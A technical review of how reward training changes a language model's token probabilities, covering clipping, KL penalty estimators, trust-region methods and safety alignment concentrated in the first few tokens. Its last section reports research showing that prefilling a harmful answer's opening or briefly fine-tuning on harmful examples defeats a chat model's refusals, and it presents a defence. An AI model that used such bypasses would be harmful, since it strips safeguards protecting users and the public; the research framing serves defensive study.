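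If the three probability groups are parts of a single sum, the tokens between 0.2 and 0.8 must contribute at least 259 percent of the full norm, mostly opposing the rare tokens' contribution. Averaging may also raise the ratio, since a mean over a few strong tokens is larger than a mean over all tokens. Either way, 409 percent measures the strength of the rare tokens' contribution alone, and it doesn't mean that they account for four-fifths of what the model learns.

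The paper also measures the angle between the main direction of each token group's gradient and that of the full gradient in each layer. At 0° the directions coincide, and at 90° they are perpendicular. Rare tokens were closest to the full gradient, at 27.8°, compared with 42.9° for tokens above 0.8 and 44.2° for high-entropy tokens. The measure ignores sign, so a group whose gradient pointed in exactly the opposite direction would also score 0°.

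### Clipping holds back rare tokens

Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so many trainers use each batch for several updates. GRPO and related methods keep these updates stable by clipping. With a typical limit of 20 percent, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than a fifth since the batch was generated. The same limit applies to falls in probability when the advantage is negative.

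Rare tokens reach these limits much sooner. In the two-option example, the token that went from 0.02 to 0.024 rose by 21 percent in a single update, already over the limit. A token at 0.98 cannot rise by more than about 2 percent. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* derives that the variance of the relative change grows roughly with (1 − π)², where π is the token's probability, and a fit to training data gave an exponent of 1.90. When trainers made 16 updates per batch, ordinary clipping removed 35 to 50 percent of tokens with probabilities below 0.4 but only 5 to 15 percent of those above 0.8.

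Rare tokens dominate the gradient when the trainer makes few updates per batch, and probable tokens dominate when it makes many. Clipping doesn't keep the model near its reference, because each batch resets the clipping limits around the model's current probabilities. A token's probability can therefore still rise a long way over many batches.

### Where the shifts remain after training

*Sparse but Critical* examines the effect of hundreds of gradient updates, rather than one, by comparing Qwen2.5-32B with two reward-trained versions of it. One version, SimpleRL, was trained with a fairly conservative form of GRPO. The other was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit from 20 to 28 percent. Each trained model wrote 32 answers to every problem in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school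 students, and was compared with the original model on those answers.

They measured local shift with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which is the average of each model's KL divergence from the midpoint of the two models' distributions. Unlike KL, it is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The shift was close to zero at more than 83 percent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL. DAPO used no KL penalty, which is good evidence that reward training alone can leave most tokens nearly unchanged. The two recipes differ in several ways, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of a penalty. Shifts were similarly sparse on graduate-level science questions and in reward-trained versions of Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

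Part of the sparsity comes from how the team measured it. Their main figures cover only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 70 percent, because the models sampled only from those. If the same token has more than 70 percent in both models, the measured shift is zero, even if another token has risen from 0.1 to 20 percent. The shifts were still sparse when the team estimated the full distributions, but a token that rises from almost nothing to 1 percent adds only about 0.0035 nats to the full JS divergence. These results therefore can't rule out small increases in rare behaviour, and limiting the total divergence is a weak safeguard against them.

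On average, shifts were largest at the start of a response, smaller in the middle and slightly larger again near the end. The team attributes the early peak to choosing an approach and the later rise to formatting the answer and stopping. Safety training also concentrates its changes early in the response. Individual responses varied widely and had large shifts scattered throughout. The word alone was a poor predictor of the size of the shift. For example, "the" was among the most common tokens at heavily shifted positions, but the shift was small at most of its occurrences.

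Positions that stayed the same mostly had low entropy, but the entropy of the positions that shifted depended on the training method. SimpleRL's large shifts were mainly at uncertain positions, while DAPO also overturned many confident predictions. To isolate the effect of clipping, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the upper clipping limit. The tighter limit produced fewer shifted positions, but the largest shifts were larger. Limiting each update more tightly may therefore concentrate the change in fewer positions instead of shrinking it everywhere.

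Most shifts reorder tokens that the original model already ranked near the top. At positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, more than 80 percent of DAPO's top choices and more than 90 percent of SimpleRL's were among the original model's top three. Only about 5 percent of DAPO's top choices at these positions, and almost none of SimpleRL's, had a probability below 0.01 in the original model. This is consistent with the small average push on tokens that the model rarely samples.

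Supervised fine-tuning of the same original model on 42,000 reasoning examples derived from DeepSeek's R1 model changed far more, with large shifts across the whole response. Some of this probably reflects a new writing style, since the examples came from a different model. Still, the comparison shows that fine-tuning does not automatically produce sparse shifts.

### Swapping a few tokens

To test the effect on the outcome, the team swapped tokens between the two models only where the JS divergence exceeded a threshold, set between 0.03 and 0.1 for these models. In the forward experiment, the original model generated the text and the trained model supplied the replacement tokens. In the reverse experiment, the trained model generated the text and the original model supplied the replacements. The table counts only replacements that changed the token.

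| Trained model and test | Direction | Tokens changed per response | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Forward | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Reverse | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
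| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | Forward | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | Reverse | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | Forward | 230 | 6.5% | 5.0% | over 33% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | Reverse | 181 | 9.9% | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

Replacing 1.5 to 8 percent of the original model's tokens with the trained model's choices raised its accuracy to that of the trained model, and replacing 5 to 10 percent in the other direction removed the gains. It is surprising that so few replacements were enough. Making all the replacements in the first direction should recover most of the gain almost by construction, because the mixture then differs from the trained model only where the two already nearly agree.

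Accuracy changed gradually as the team allowed more replacements. So a real reward-trained model depends on dozens or hundreds of small choices rather than one decisive token like the "minus" in the running example. The first few replacements already had a measurable effect, since each one changes the text from which the model continues. Many of the replaced tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, so someone who inspected them one by one might well have concluded that nothing important had changed.

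A second study by the same Alibaba team, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), asks which measure best finds the tokens that matter. The JS divergence tells us how far two distributions differ but not which token gained. The study therefore uses a signed difference for the token that the original model actually drew:

Δ log p = log π_trained − log π_original.

A strongly negative Δ log p means training made the token much less likely. The researchers let the original model write and replaced a token only when its Δ log p fell below a threshold. Using three pairs of models on AIME 2024, they compared this rule with replacing tokens at high-divergence positions, at high-entropy positions and at random.

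The signed difference reached the trained model's accuracy after replacing about 10 percent of tokens. Divergence needed more replacements and entropy needed the most, but every rule reached that accuracy within about 30 percent and easily beat random replacement. The signed rule has an advantage because it doesn't replace tokens that the trained model already favors. The gap between divergence and entropy is more informative, because entropy should have done at least as well as divergence if it marked the important positions perfectly.

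### The dispute over uncertain and improbable tokens

These results bear on a dispute about which tokens training should focus on. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for high-entropy tokens. Among more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems, just over half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, close to that of an even choice between two options. The most uncertain tokens were often words that open or redirect a step of reasoning, such as "suppose", "however" and "wait". The most certain tokens mostly completed a word or an expression.

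Wang and colleagues then trained models with DAPO but kept only the gradients from the top 20 percent of tokens by entropy in each batch. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter model from 55.8 to 63.5 percent on AIME 2024 and from 45.6 to 56.7 percent on AIME 2025. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the gain was 4.1 points for that model, 3.0 for the 14-billion-parameter model and only 0.5 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Training the smallest model on the other 80 percent of tokens gave much worse results. The 32-billion-parameter model also did better on programming problems, although it was trained only on mathematics problems. A test on Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result, but accuracy was so low that Wang and colleagues consider it less convincing.

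In the experiment, gradients from a fifth of the tokens could be enough, but the other four-fifths can still change because updates to the shared weights affect them too. In an ordinary DAPO run, 87 percent of the positions in the top fifth by entropy under the trained model were also in the top fifth under the original model. But a position's entropy can stay the same while its token probabilities shift a lot, as with the swap of "plus" and "minus" in the running example.

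Yang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that the gradients of improbable tokens overwhelm the useful gradients of probable ones. Their two remedies are to reduce the advantage of improbable tokens and to update those tokens before probable ones. On the islander puzzles, the remedies together improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance by 46 percent relative to ordinary GRPO. On mathematics, the gains were about a point, and using both remedies was no better than using one. Removing the gradients of probable tokens made the puzzle results much worse.

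*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* instead gives improbable tokens more weight, and reports gains over DAPO. It also tests what happens when a model can't sample its least probable tokens during training. Even a mild filter, which removed only the least probable tokens that together held 5 percent of the probability, lowered the final accuracy considerably. Because the filter prevents the model from trying those tokens, the drop is better evidence for the importance of exploration than for the importance of large gradients.

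The two sides are partly describing different tokens. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) finds that high entropy and a low probability for the chosen token tend to occur together but are not equivalent. A token with probability 0.02 may be one of fifty equally likely options, where the entropy is 3.9 nats, or the only alternative to a token with probability 0.98, where the entropy is 0.1 nats. The chosen token gets the same push in both cases. According to the review of earlier work in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026), low-probability tokens chosen at low-entropy positions are a major source of instability. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* finds that clipping mostly removes these tokens.

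High entropy also doesn't always mean that the model faces a real choice between tokens. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a distribution with one clear favourite and a long, flat tail has high entropy even though the next token is hardly in doubt. If the favourite has a probability of 0.8 and a thousand other tokens share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.9 nats, nearly three times that of an even choice between two tokens. The paper proposes using the gap between the two most probable tokens instead.

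*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* offers a way to reconcile these results, based on clipping. Yang and colleagues made 2 updates per batch, so improbable tokens dominated and damping them helped. Wang and colleagues made 16, so clipping had already removed many unstable tokens, and the high-entropy tokens that remained were useful. The paper tests both approaches under both schedules. The figures below give the percentage of correct answers on mathematics and table questions, and the score on Countdown, a number puzzle.

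| Task and model size | Updates per batch | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Bottom 80% by entropy | Improbable tokens damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 2 | 38.7 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 33.4 |
| Mathematics, 7B | 16 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 30.1 | 26.5 |
| Table questions, 7B | 2 | 68.4 | 64.3 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| Table questions, 7B | 16 | 65.8 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| Countdown, 3B | 2 | 73.3 | 70.6 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
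| Countdown, 3B | 16 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 74.0 | 57.4 |

These results only partly support the reconciliation. Damping improbable tokens did more harm with 16 updates than with 2 on mathematics and Countdown, as the theory predicts. But it also did harm with 2 updates, where it should have helped, and on table questions it helped slightly under both schedules. The test was somewhat unfair to Yang and colleagues, because it combined both remedies on every task, while they recommend only one for mathematics, at a milder setting.

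The 80/20 result doesn't hold as a general rule either. Training on only the highest-entropy fifth of tokens did worse than training on all of them in every row, and on table questions it also did worse than training on the lower-entropy four-fifths. Wang and colleagues found their large gains in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and these tests only go up to 7 billion. The original finding may well hold for large models on mathematics, but it doesn't establish that low-entropy tokens are unimportant.

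Gains from reweighting tokens are weak evidence about which tokens matter, because opposite weightings can produce nearly the same gain. *Sparse but Critical* includes a small experiment in which DAPO gave extra weight either to tokens whose distributions had recently changed a lot or to tokens whose distributions had changed little. Average accuracy over three mathematics tests rose from 42.5 percent to 45.1 percent in the first case and 44.9 percent in the second.

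### Pressure, shift and effect compared

The reward gradient, the local shift and the effect on the outcome agree best where the model is nearly certain of the next token both before and after training. These positions make up most of a response. The gradient there is small, the distribution hardly changes, and swapping the original and trained models' tokens usually doesn't affect the outcome.

Findings conflict most on rare tokens. A rare token gets the largest push each time it appears, but clipping often limits that push, and few of the tokens that become the most probable started out very improbable. The gradient is usually small where the model is confident, yet DAPO produced large shifts at some of these positions through repeated updates, weights shared with other tokens, or both. High entropy predicts a larger gradient fairly well, but divergence is better at identifying the tokens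 that account for better answers.

Entropy and gradient size are poor substitutes for a direct comparison with the reference model when deciding where a KL penalty or an anchor is needed. That comparison ranks tokens by how much training changed their probabilities, but it doesn't measure their effect on the answer.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, much of it from AIME, which has only 30 problems a year. The rest comes from logic and number puzzles, table questions, science questions and one programming benchmark. The swapping experiments used only AIME. A program can check the answers to all these tasks, and nearly all the models belong to the Qwen family. None of the experiments trained a model on a reward model's ratings. In that kind of training, the decisive tokens may involve tone or flattery and could appear in quite different places.

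## How strongly the KL penalty corrects each token

Measuring a local shift exactly requires comparing two complete next-token distributions. A vocabulary can hold more than 100,000 tokens, so trainers usually estimate the divergence from the one token that the model sampled. The common estimates roughly agree on the size of the divergence but give very different penalty gradients, and one of them gives no correction at all if it is used in the wrong place.

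### Three estimates from one token

Let ρ = π(y | s) / π_ref(y | s), the factor by which training has changed the probability of the drawn token. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, compare three estimates, which practitioners call k1, k2 and k3:

k1 = log ρ,

k2 = ½ (log ρ)²,

k3 = log ρ + 1/ρ − 1.

When the model draws tokens from its own distribution, the average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition. Single values of k1 are noisy, and negative whenever the drawn token has lost probability. k3 adds the term 1/ρ − 1, which averages zero, so the average of k3 is also the KL divergence. k3 is never negative and is usually less noisy than k1. The average of k2 differs from the KL divergence, but only slightly when the two models are close.

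A trainer can put the KL estimate in the reward or in the loss. If the estimate is in the reward, the trainer subtracts β times its value, treated as a constant, and the policy gradient then makes heavily penalized tokens less likely. If it is in the loss, the trainer differentiates the estimate directly. Early training on human feedback used k1 in the reward, while GRPO popularized k3 in the loss.

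The gradient of an average estimate k has two parts:

∇E[k] = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k ∇ log π ].

The first part arises because π appears in the formula for k, and the second because changing π changes which tokens the model samples. Automatic differentiation cannot differentiate through the sampling, so putting k in the loss gives only the first part, while putting it in the reward gives only the second. An estimate can therefore be correct on average and still have the wrong gradient.

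### The pull on a raised or lowered token

Since the reference model is frozen, ∇ log ρ equals ∇ log π, and the gradient of each estimate in the loss is a coefficient times ∇ log π. Minimizing the loss lowers the sampled token's probability when this coefficient is positive and raises it when the coefficient is negative.

| Estimate in the loss | Coefficient | Token raised from 0.01 to 0.90 | Token lowered from 0.90 to 0.01 |
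|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k2 | log ρ | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| k3 | 1 − 1/ρ | 0.99 | −89 |

The coefficient of k1 is 1 for every token, whatever the reference model's probabilities are. Its average effect is zero:

Σᵥ π(v) ∇ log π(v) = Σᵥ ∇π(v) = ∇1 = 0.

When k1 is used as a loss term, each update lowers the probability of whichever token the model sampled, and over many samples these changes cancel. The term therefore adds noise to training but no KL penalty, even though the logged KL may be accurate.

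With k2, the coefficient is log ρ, which is k1. Using k2 in the loss therefore gives the same gradient as using k1 in the reward, E[ k1 ∇ log π ]. This is the complete gradient of the local shift, because the other part of k1's gradient is zero. So k2 has the correct gradient even though its average does not equal the local shift.

For k3 the π in the average cancels the π in 1/ρ:

E[ (1 − 1/ρ) ∇ log π ] = −Σᵥ π_ref(v) ∇ log π(v) = ∇KL( π_ref ‖ π ).

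This is the gradient of the opposite KL, with the reference model first. Both divergences are zero when the models are identical, but they penalize different changes.

The coefficient of k3 on a raised token never exceeds 1, no matter how improbable the token used to be. With β = 0.1 and an advantage of 0.5, k2 cancels the reward's push once the token has become e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as before. The pull from k3 stays below 0.1, so every draw of that token still pushes it up. On a lowered token, k3 pulls very hard, but the model now draws that token only once in a hundred times. When each coefficient is multiplied by how often the model draws the token, the raised token gets 0.89 from k3 and 4.05 from k2, and the lowered token gets −0.89 from k3 and −0.045 from k2. So k3 corrects the lowered token much more strongly on average than k2 does, but through very large updates that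 most batches won't contain.

### How the opposite KL treats rare behaviour

The difference matters most for protection against rare events. If fine-tuning makes a one-in-a-million event happen half the time, the usual KL is at least 6.2 nats. With the reference model as the first argument, the minimum is 0.69 nats, and it would be about the same for an event that was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

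The optimum changes accordingly. In place of the exponential formula for the exact optimum, Tang and Munos give

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / ( λ − r(y) ),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0.1, the exact KL penalty holds the one-in-a-million trick that alone earns the full reward to about 2 percent. This formula gives 90 percent. The cap of e^(1/β) on how much more probable a response can become no longer applies.

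The opposite KL is stronger than the usual KL in some respects. At β = 0.05, it limits the trick to 95 percent, while the usual KL allows 99.8 percent. It also heavily penalizes the model for abandoning behaviours that were common in the reference model, much as an imitation loss would, so a developer who mainly wants to preserve existing behaviour might prefer it. But someone who chose β by reasoning about the usual KL would misjudge how well the opposite KL guards against new behaviour.

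### What per-token losses leave out

An early token affects which texts the model goes on to write, and so how large the later shifts are. The gradient of the total divergence takes account of this:

E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) × ( log ρₜ + log ρₜ₊₁ + … + log ρ_T ) ].

The choice at step t affects its own log-ratio, log ρₜ, and all later ones. A loss that sums k2 over the tokens corrects that choice using only log ρₜ.

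Suppose the fine-tuned and reference models both open a response with word A or word B, each with probability 0.5. After A, they diverge by 2 nats over the rest of the response, and after B they agree completely. The total divergence is 1 nat, and the fine-tuned model could reduce it by choosing B more often. The full gradient pushes A's logit down by 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. A per-token loss has zero gradient on the opening logits, because the two models have the same probabilities there.

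With k3 in the loss, each token's divergence puts the reference model first, but the preceding text comes from the trained model. Tang and Munos point out that the sum of the per-token gradients is not even part of the gradient of any divergence between whole responses.

Putting k1 in the reward restores the missing terms if the trainer credits each token with all later penalties. This follows the stated objective more closely, but it isn't always safer, because the full gradient also favours early choices that lead to text on which the two models agree. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment had reached text of this kind.

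### Experiments with the estimates

Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on a choice among 100 options, where they could calculate the right answer. When they trained the model to minimize the KL divergence with k1 in the loss, the divergence grew because noise moved the model at random. With k3 the divergence fell, but more slowly than with the correct gradient. When they added a reward, training with the correct gradient came closer to the exact optimum as the number of samples rose, while training with k3 converged on the optimum for the KL in the opposite direction.

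Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. With k1 in the loss, the model gained the least reward for a given divergence, whatever the value of β. With k3, it gained about as much as with the correct gradient. Tang and Munos suggest that the models stayed close enough to the reference model for the two directions of KL to be nearly equal. The coefficients support this explanation, since for a token that has become 5 percent more probable, k2 gives 0.049 and k3 gives 0.048.

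A second experiment started with a large divergence. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on its own responses to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, with the divergence as the only objective. Putting k3 in the loss reduced the divergence only slightly, while the correct per-token gradient reduced it steadily. Gradients that included the later tokens worked better still, particularly with noise reduction.

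The agreement at low divergence is reassuring about average behaviour. But k2 and k3 differ most at the few tokens that reward training shifts a lot. If one penalty restrained a rare behaviour and the other did not, a curve of average reward against total divergence would not show the difference.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3 in both places. They call KL(π_ref ‖ π) the forward KL, which Tang and Munos call the reverse KL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with four values of β from 0.05 to 1, always on fresh samples from the current model.

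| Estimate and place | Average penalty gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Gradient of the total divergence | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Usual KL minus a version of the opposite KL | Full or partial collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Opposite KL at each token | Stable |

The arithmetic plausibly explains the collapse with k3 in the reward. For the token lowered from 0.90 to 0.01, k3 is 90 − 1 − 4.5 = 84.5. Used as a penalty in the reward, this heavily penalises sampling a token that is highly probable under the reference model, and so lowers the token's probability further. For the same token, k1 is −4.5, which acts as a bonus and helps the probability recover.

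Putting k1 in the reward gave better models than putting k3 in the loss, the other stable arrangement. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was higher by a relative average of 6.2 percent on mathematics, the subject of the training, and 19.1 percent on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's gains were 15.9 percent on mathematics and 3.7 percent on the sciences. The advantage looks consistent, but only Qwen gained more on the sciences, so these results don't show that the correct gradient is especially good for unfamiliar tasks.

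The comparison also changes two things at once, because k1 in the reward uses the usual direction of KL and also includes the later tokens. Shah and colleagues did not test k2, which could have separated the two. They did try k3 in both the reward and the loss, which together give the correct gradient. This beat k3 in the loss alone, so the gradient seems to matter more than the estimate. As the theory predicts, KL(π_ref ‖ π) stayed lower with k3 in the loss, but they could not use this to explain the difference in accuracy.

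Higher values of β reduced accuracy in both stable arrangements. In a further test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, training without a penalty did best. The penalty was more useful when the model was trained on responses written by its earlier versions. This training was unstable without a penalty, and both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilized it.

### Current practice

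*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that nearly every GRPO implementation still uses k3 in the loss, and recommends putting the KL in the reward until libraries ship a corrected version. This recommendation follows from the mathematics, but the large gain the collection cites outside the training subject matches Shah and colleagues' result for Qwen, not for Llama. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes combining the two estimators by reporting the value of k3 and using the gradient of k2.

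All these results assume that the tokens come from the model whose probabilities the trainer is comparing. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, which calculates k3 for each token, the result no longer estimates the KL in either direction if the tokens come from any other source. Reusing a batch for several updates breaks the assumption, because the model has changed since it generated the tokens. The gradient of k2 then becomes biased too, though generally less than the others, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*.

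One way around this is to build the reward into a squared loss, ½ ( log π(y) − log π*(y) )², where π is the model being trained and π* is the model that exactly maximizes reward minus the usual KL penalty. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) explains that on samples from the current model, this loss has the same gradient as KL(π ‖ π*). On samples from older models, its minimum is still at π*, provided those samples could include every response that π* might produce. Moonshot trained its Kimi models with a related loss, but used the model that generated each batch as the reference.

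### Limits on movement within a batch

That substitution changes what the penalty protects. A penalty against a frozen reference model keeps pulling the trained model back for as long as the two differ. Clipping and other trust regions limit how far updates may move the model from the one that generated the batch, so the limit resets with every batch. At 20 percent per batch, a token's probability could rise from 0.01 to 0.90 in 25 batches. Trust regions keep training stable and slow drift away from the reference model, but they don't pull the model back toward it.

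*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that clipping is a poor measure of how far the model has moved. Here μ is the model that generated the batch, π is the model being trained, and r is the ratio π/μ of their probabilities for the drawn token. The total variation distance between the two next-token distributions, which is the amount of probability that has moved, equals half the average of |r − 1| over tokens drawn from μ. Clipping tests |r − 1| at a single token, so it relies on a noisy one-sample estimate of that average. With a 20 percent limit, a token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100 and far exceeds the limit, though little probability has moved. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81 and stays within the limit, though 0.19 of the probability has moved.

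Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) drops an update if it would move the sampled token's probability ratio further from one and the divergence at that position already exceeds a threshold. To save memory, it estimates the divergence from either the change in the sampled token's probability alone or the changes in the probabilities of the 20 most probable tokens. The two versions performed about equally well.

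An experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model shows that training can fail because of updates to very few tokens. The training set held 1,460 problems that the model could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach perfect accuracy. Without a trust region, training collapsed. It stayed stable when the team blocked only updates that lowered the probability of a token in a poorly scoring response after that probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. These were at most 0.5 percent of updates, so they would hardly have affected an average over all updates. When the team raised the threshold to 0.8, training collapsed again.

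Many systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Training was stable when the trust region was measured from the generating program's probabilities, but not when it was measured from recomputed ones. In five larger experiments on mathematics, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with clipping and reached higher accuracy.

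However, the new measure is more permissive for rare behaviour. When a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the change is only about 0.01, far below a typical DPPO threshold of 0.15, so the method would allow the whole rise in one batch. Clipping at 20 percent would spread it over about 51 batches. Qi and colleagues see this as an advantage because rare tokens help the model explore, and relaxing the limit on tokens with probability below 0.1 sped up learning in their tests. But restraining rare behaviour then depends more on the reference penalty, which many of these recipes omit.

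### Pulling back and predicting the next step

Dropping an update stops a token from moving further but does nothing to bring it back. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace the hard cutoff with a weight on each update. For updates that move a token away from μ, the weight is

1 − |π − μ| / δ,

which shrinks as the token's probability approaches the boundary δ and turns negative beyond it. The method matched or beat the best alternative in six settings, and it outperformed an ordinary KL penalty towards μ in all of them.

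Their analysis of KL penalties finds the same weakness in k3 described above. Its pull on a token whose probability has risen is bounded, so when the penalty weight is small, the penalty cannot cancel the reward at any ratio. The gains in their experiments are evidence that their own method works, but not yet for their explanation of why. The experiments set δ to 12.5, and a probability cannot change by more than 1, so if that number enters the formula as written, the method's weight never falls below 0.92 and the method never pulls the token back.

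*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) refines the test of direction. Raising one token's probability lowers all the others, so an update can move the drawn token's probability away from its value under μ and still bring the whole distribution closer to μ. The paper's rule calculates whether the next step would increase the divergence. Accuracy improved over DPPO in all four settings, but the direct evidence for the mechanism is thin. In a batch of 1,024 responses, about 1,435 tokens were over the threshold, and the two rules disagreed on only 82. Among the disputed updates, 34.2 percent of those the new rule kept went on to increase the divergence, compared with 36.9 percent of those the old rule kept.

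### Limits that tighten as earlier tokens drift

DPPO applies the same threshold throughout a response. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that this is too loose at the start. The usual training objective, much like a per-token penalty, ignores how changing one token alters the probability of everything after it. The paper's bound on the resulting error weights each position in proportion to the number of tokens still to come.

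Their method, CPPO, therefore makes two changes. It lets the allowed shift grow steadily along the response, ending 25 percent above its starting value. It also keeps a running budget. If D is the shift from μ at a token and w its position weight, which falls from 1 to 0.8, an update that moves further from μ must satisfy

wD ≤ min( δ, δ + bW − S ),

where W is the sum of the weights so far, S is the weighted sum of earlier shifts, and b is the average shift that the method tolerates. Take δ = 0.15 and b = 0.015, and suppose the first ten tokens each shift by 0.03, with weights close to 1. Each is well within the limit of 0.15. But S is now 0.30 and bW is 0.15, so the allowance for the eleventh token is zero. It recovers by about 0.015 with each later token that doesn't shift.

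The table gives average accuracy in percent on the AIME contests of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

| Qwen3 model | GRPO | DPPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 27.9 | 28.2 | 31.9 |
| 1.7B base | 8.9 | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| 8B base | 24.0 | 28.9 | 31.1 |
| 30B base | 38.2 | 49.2 | 54.8 |

DPPO and CPPO used the same measure of divergence and the same δ, so the gains of 1.9 to 5.6 points come from how CPPO distributes the allowed divergence. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the position weights and the running budget each helped on their own. Shuffling the position limits among tokens gave worse results than keeping them in order, which is good evidence that early positions need tighter limits. The exact margins are uncertain because each score is the method's best during training, measured on only 90 problems.

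A rule that reacts to the single worst token can also be too strict. Mao and colleagues tested two rules from Li and colleagues' work on trust region masking, which accept or reject a whole response based on either its largest or its average divergence. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the average rule reached 49.0 percent and the maximum rule only 20.3 percent. Rejecting a response of thousands of tokens because of one extreme token discards the training signal from all its other tokens. CPPO counts the drift at every token but drops only the individual updates that exceed the allowance.

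## Opening words, decision points and final answers

CPPO sets tighter limits at the start of a response because more tokens are still to come. Some positions also matter because the words there decide the outcome. The first few words usually determine whether a model refuses a dangerous request. A model working on a problem must choose between submitting its answer and trying again, and the checker grades only the final answer. Each of these spans may be a few tokens in a response of hundreds.

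### Safety training and the first few words

Safety training changes a chat model mainly at the start of its responses, as Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They gave 330 harmful requests to chat versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. More than 96 percent of the responses began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am unable".

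The base versions of the two models, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 69 and 85 percent of the requests. When the researchers forced them to begin with a refusal phrase, the rates fell to between 1 and 16 percent, depending on the phrase. A base model already tends to keep refusing once its response opens with a refusal, so safety training can get most of its effect by making that opening likely.

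To see where training had changed the models, the team took harmful answers written by another model and compared the chat and base versions' predictions at each token. The KL divergence between the two versions was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, where their predictions were close. The chat model would almost never write such an answer itself, so these later positions add almost nothing to its total divergence from the base model on its own answers. The per-token measurements show how the chat model would behave if something else put it partway into a harmful answer.

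Someone who controls the start of a response can bypass the model's refusals. With the first five tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the Llama chat model continued harmfully in 42 percent of cases, and with forty tokens in 57 percent. Later fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples can also undo the refusals quickly. Six updates raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. The gradients and the resulting changes in the model's output were largest at the first few tokens.

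Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the text used in safety training. People who write example responses don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Reward training scores the model's own responses, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the model hardly ever produces a harmful beginning from which it could learn to recover. A KL penalty computed on the same responses therefore hardly ever applies to what the model writes after a harmful beginning.

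### A stronger constraint on the opening

If the opening carries most of the safety behaviour, protecting it during later fine-tuning should preserve that behaviour. Qi and colleagues tested this with a supervised loss that has a separate strength βₜ for each position. Let ρₜ be the factor by which fine-tuning has changed the probability of the training example's token at position t, compared with the original chat model. The loss multiplies the ordinary imitation gradient at that token by

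wₜ = 2 / (1 + ρₜ^βₜ).

Each token's weight in the loss is 1 at the start of fine-tuning and shrinks as the token becomes more probable. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as probable, its weight is 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 after that. Fine-tuning therefore changes the opening very little but can still change the rest of the response freely.

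The same loss follows from a reward objective with a separate KL weight at each position, but it works differently from a KL penalty. The weight never becomes negative, so it slows the rise in a token's probability without pushing that probability back down. Unlike clipping, the loss always compares the model with the same frozen copy.

The table gives results for the Llama chat model, in percent. The task score measures word overlap for the summaries and database queries, and accuracy for the maths problems.

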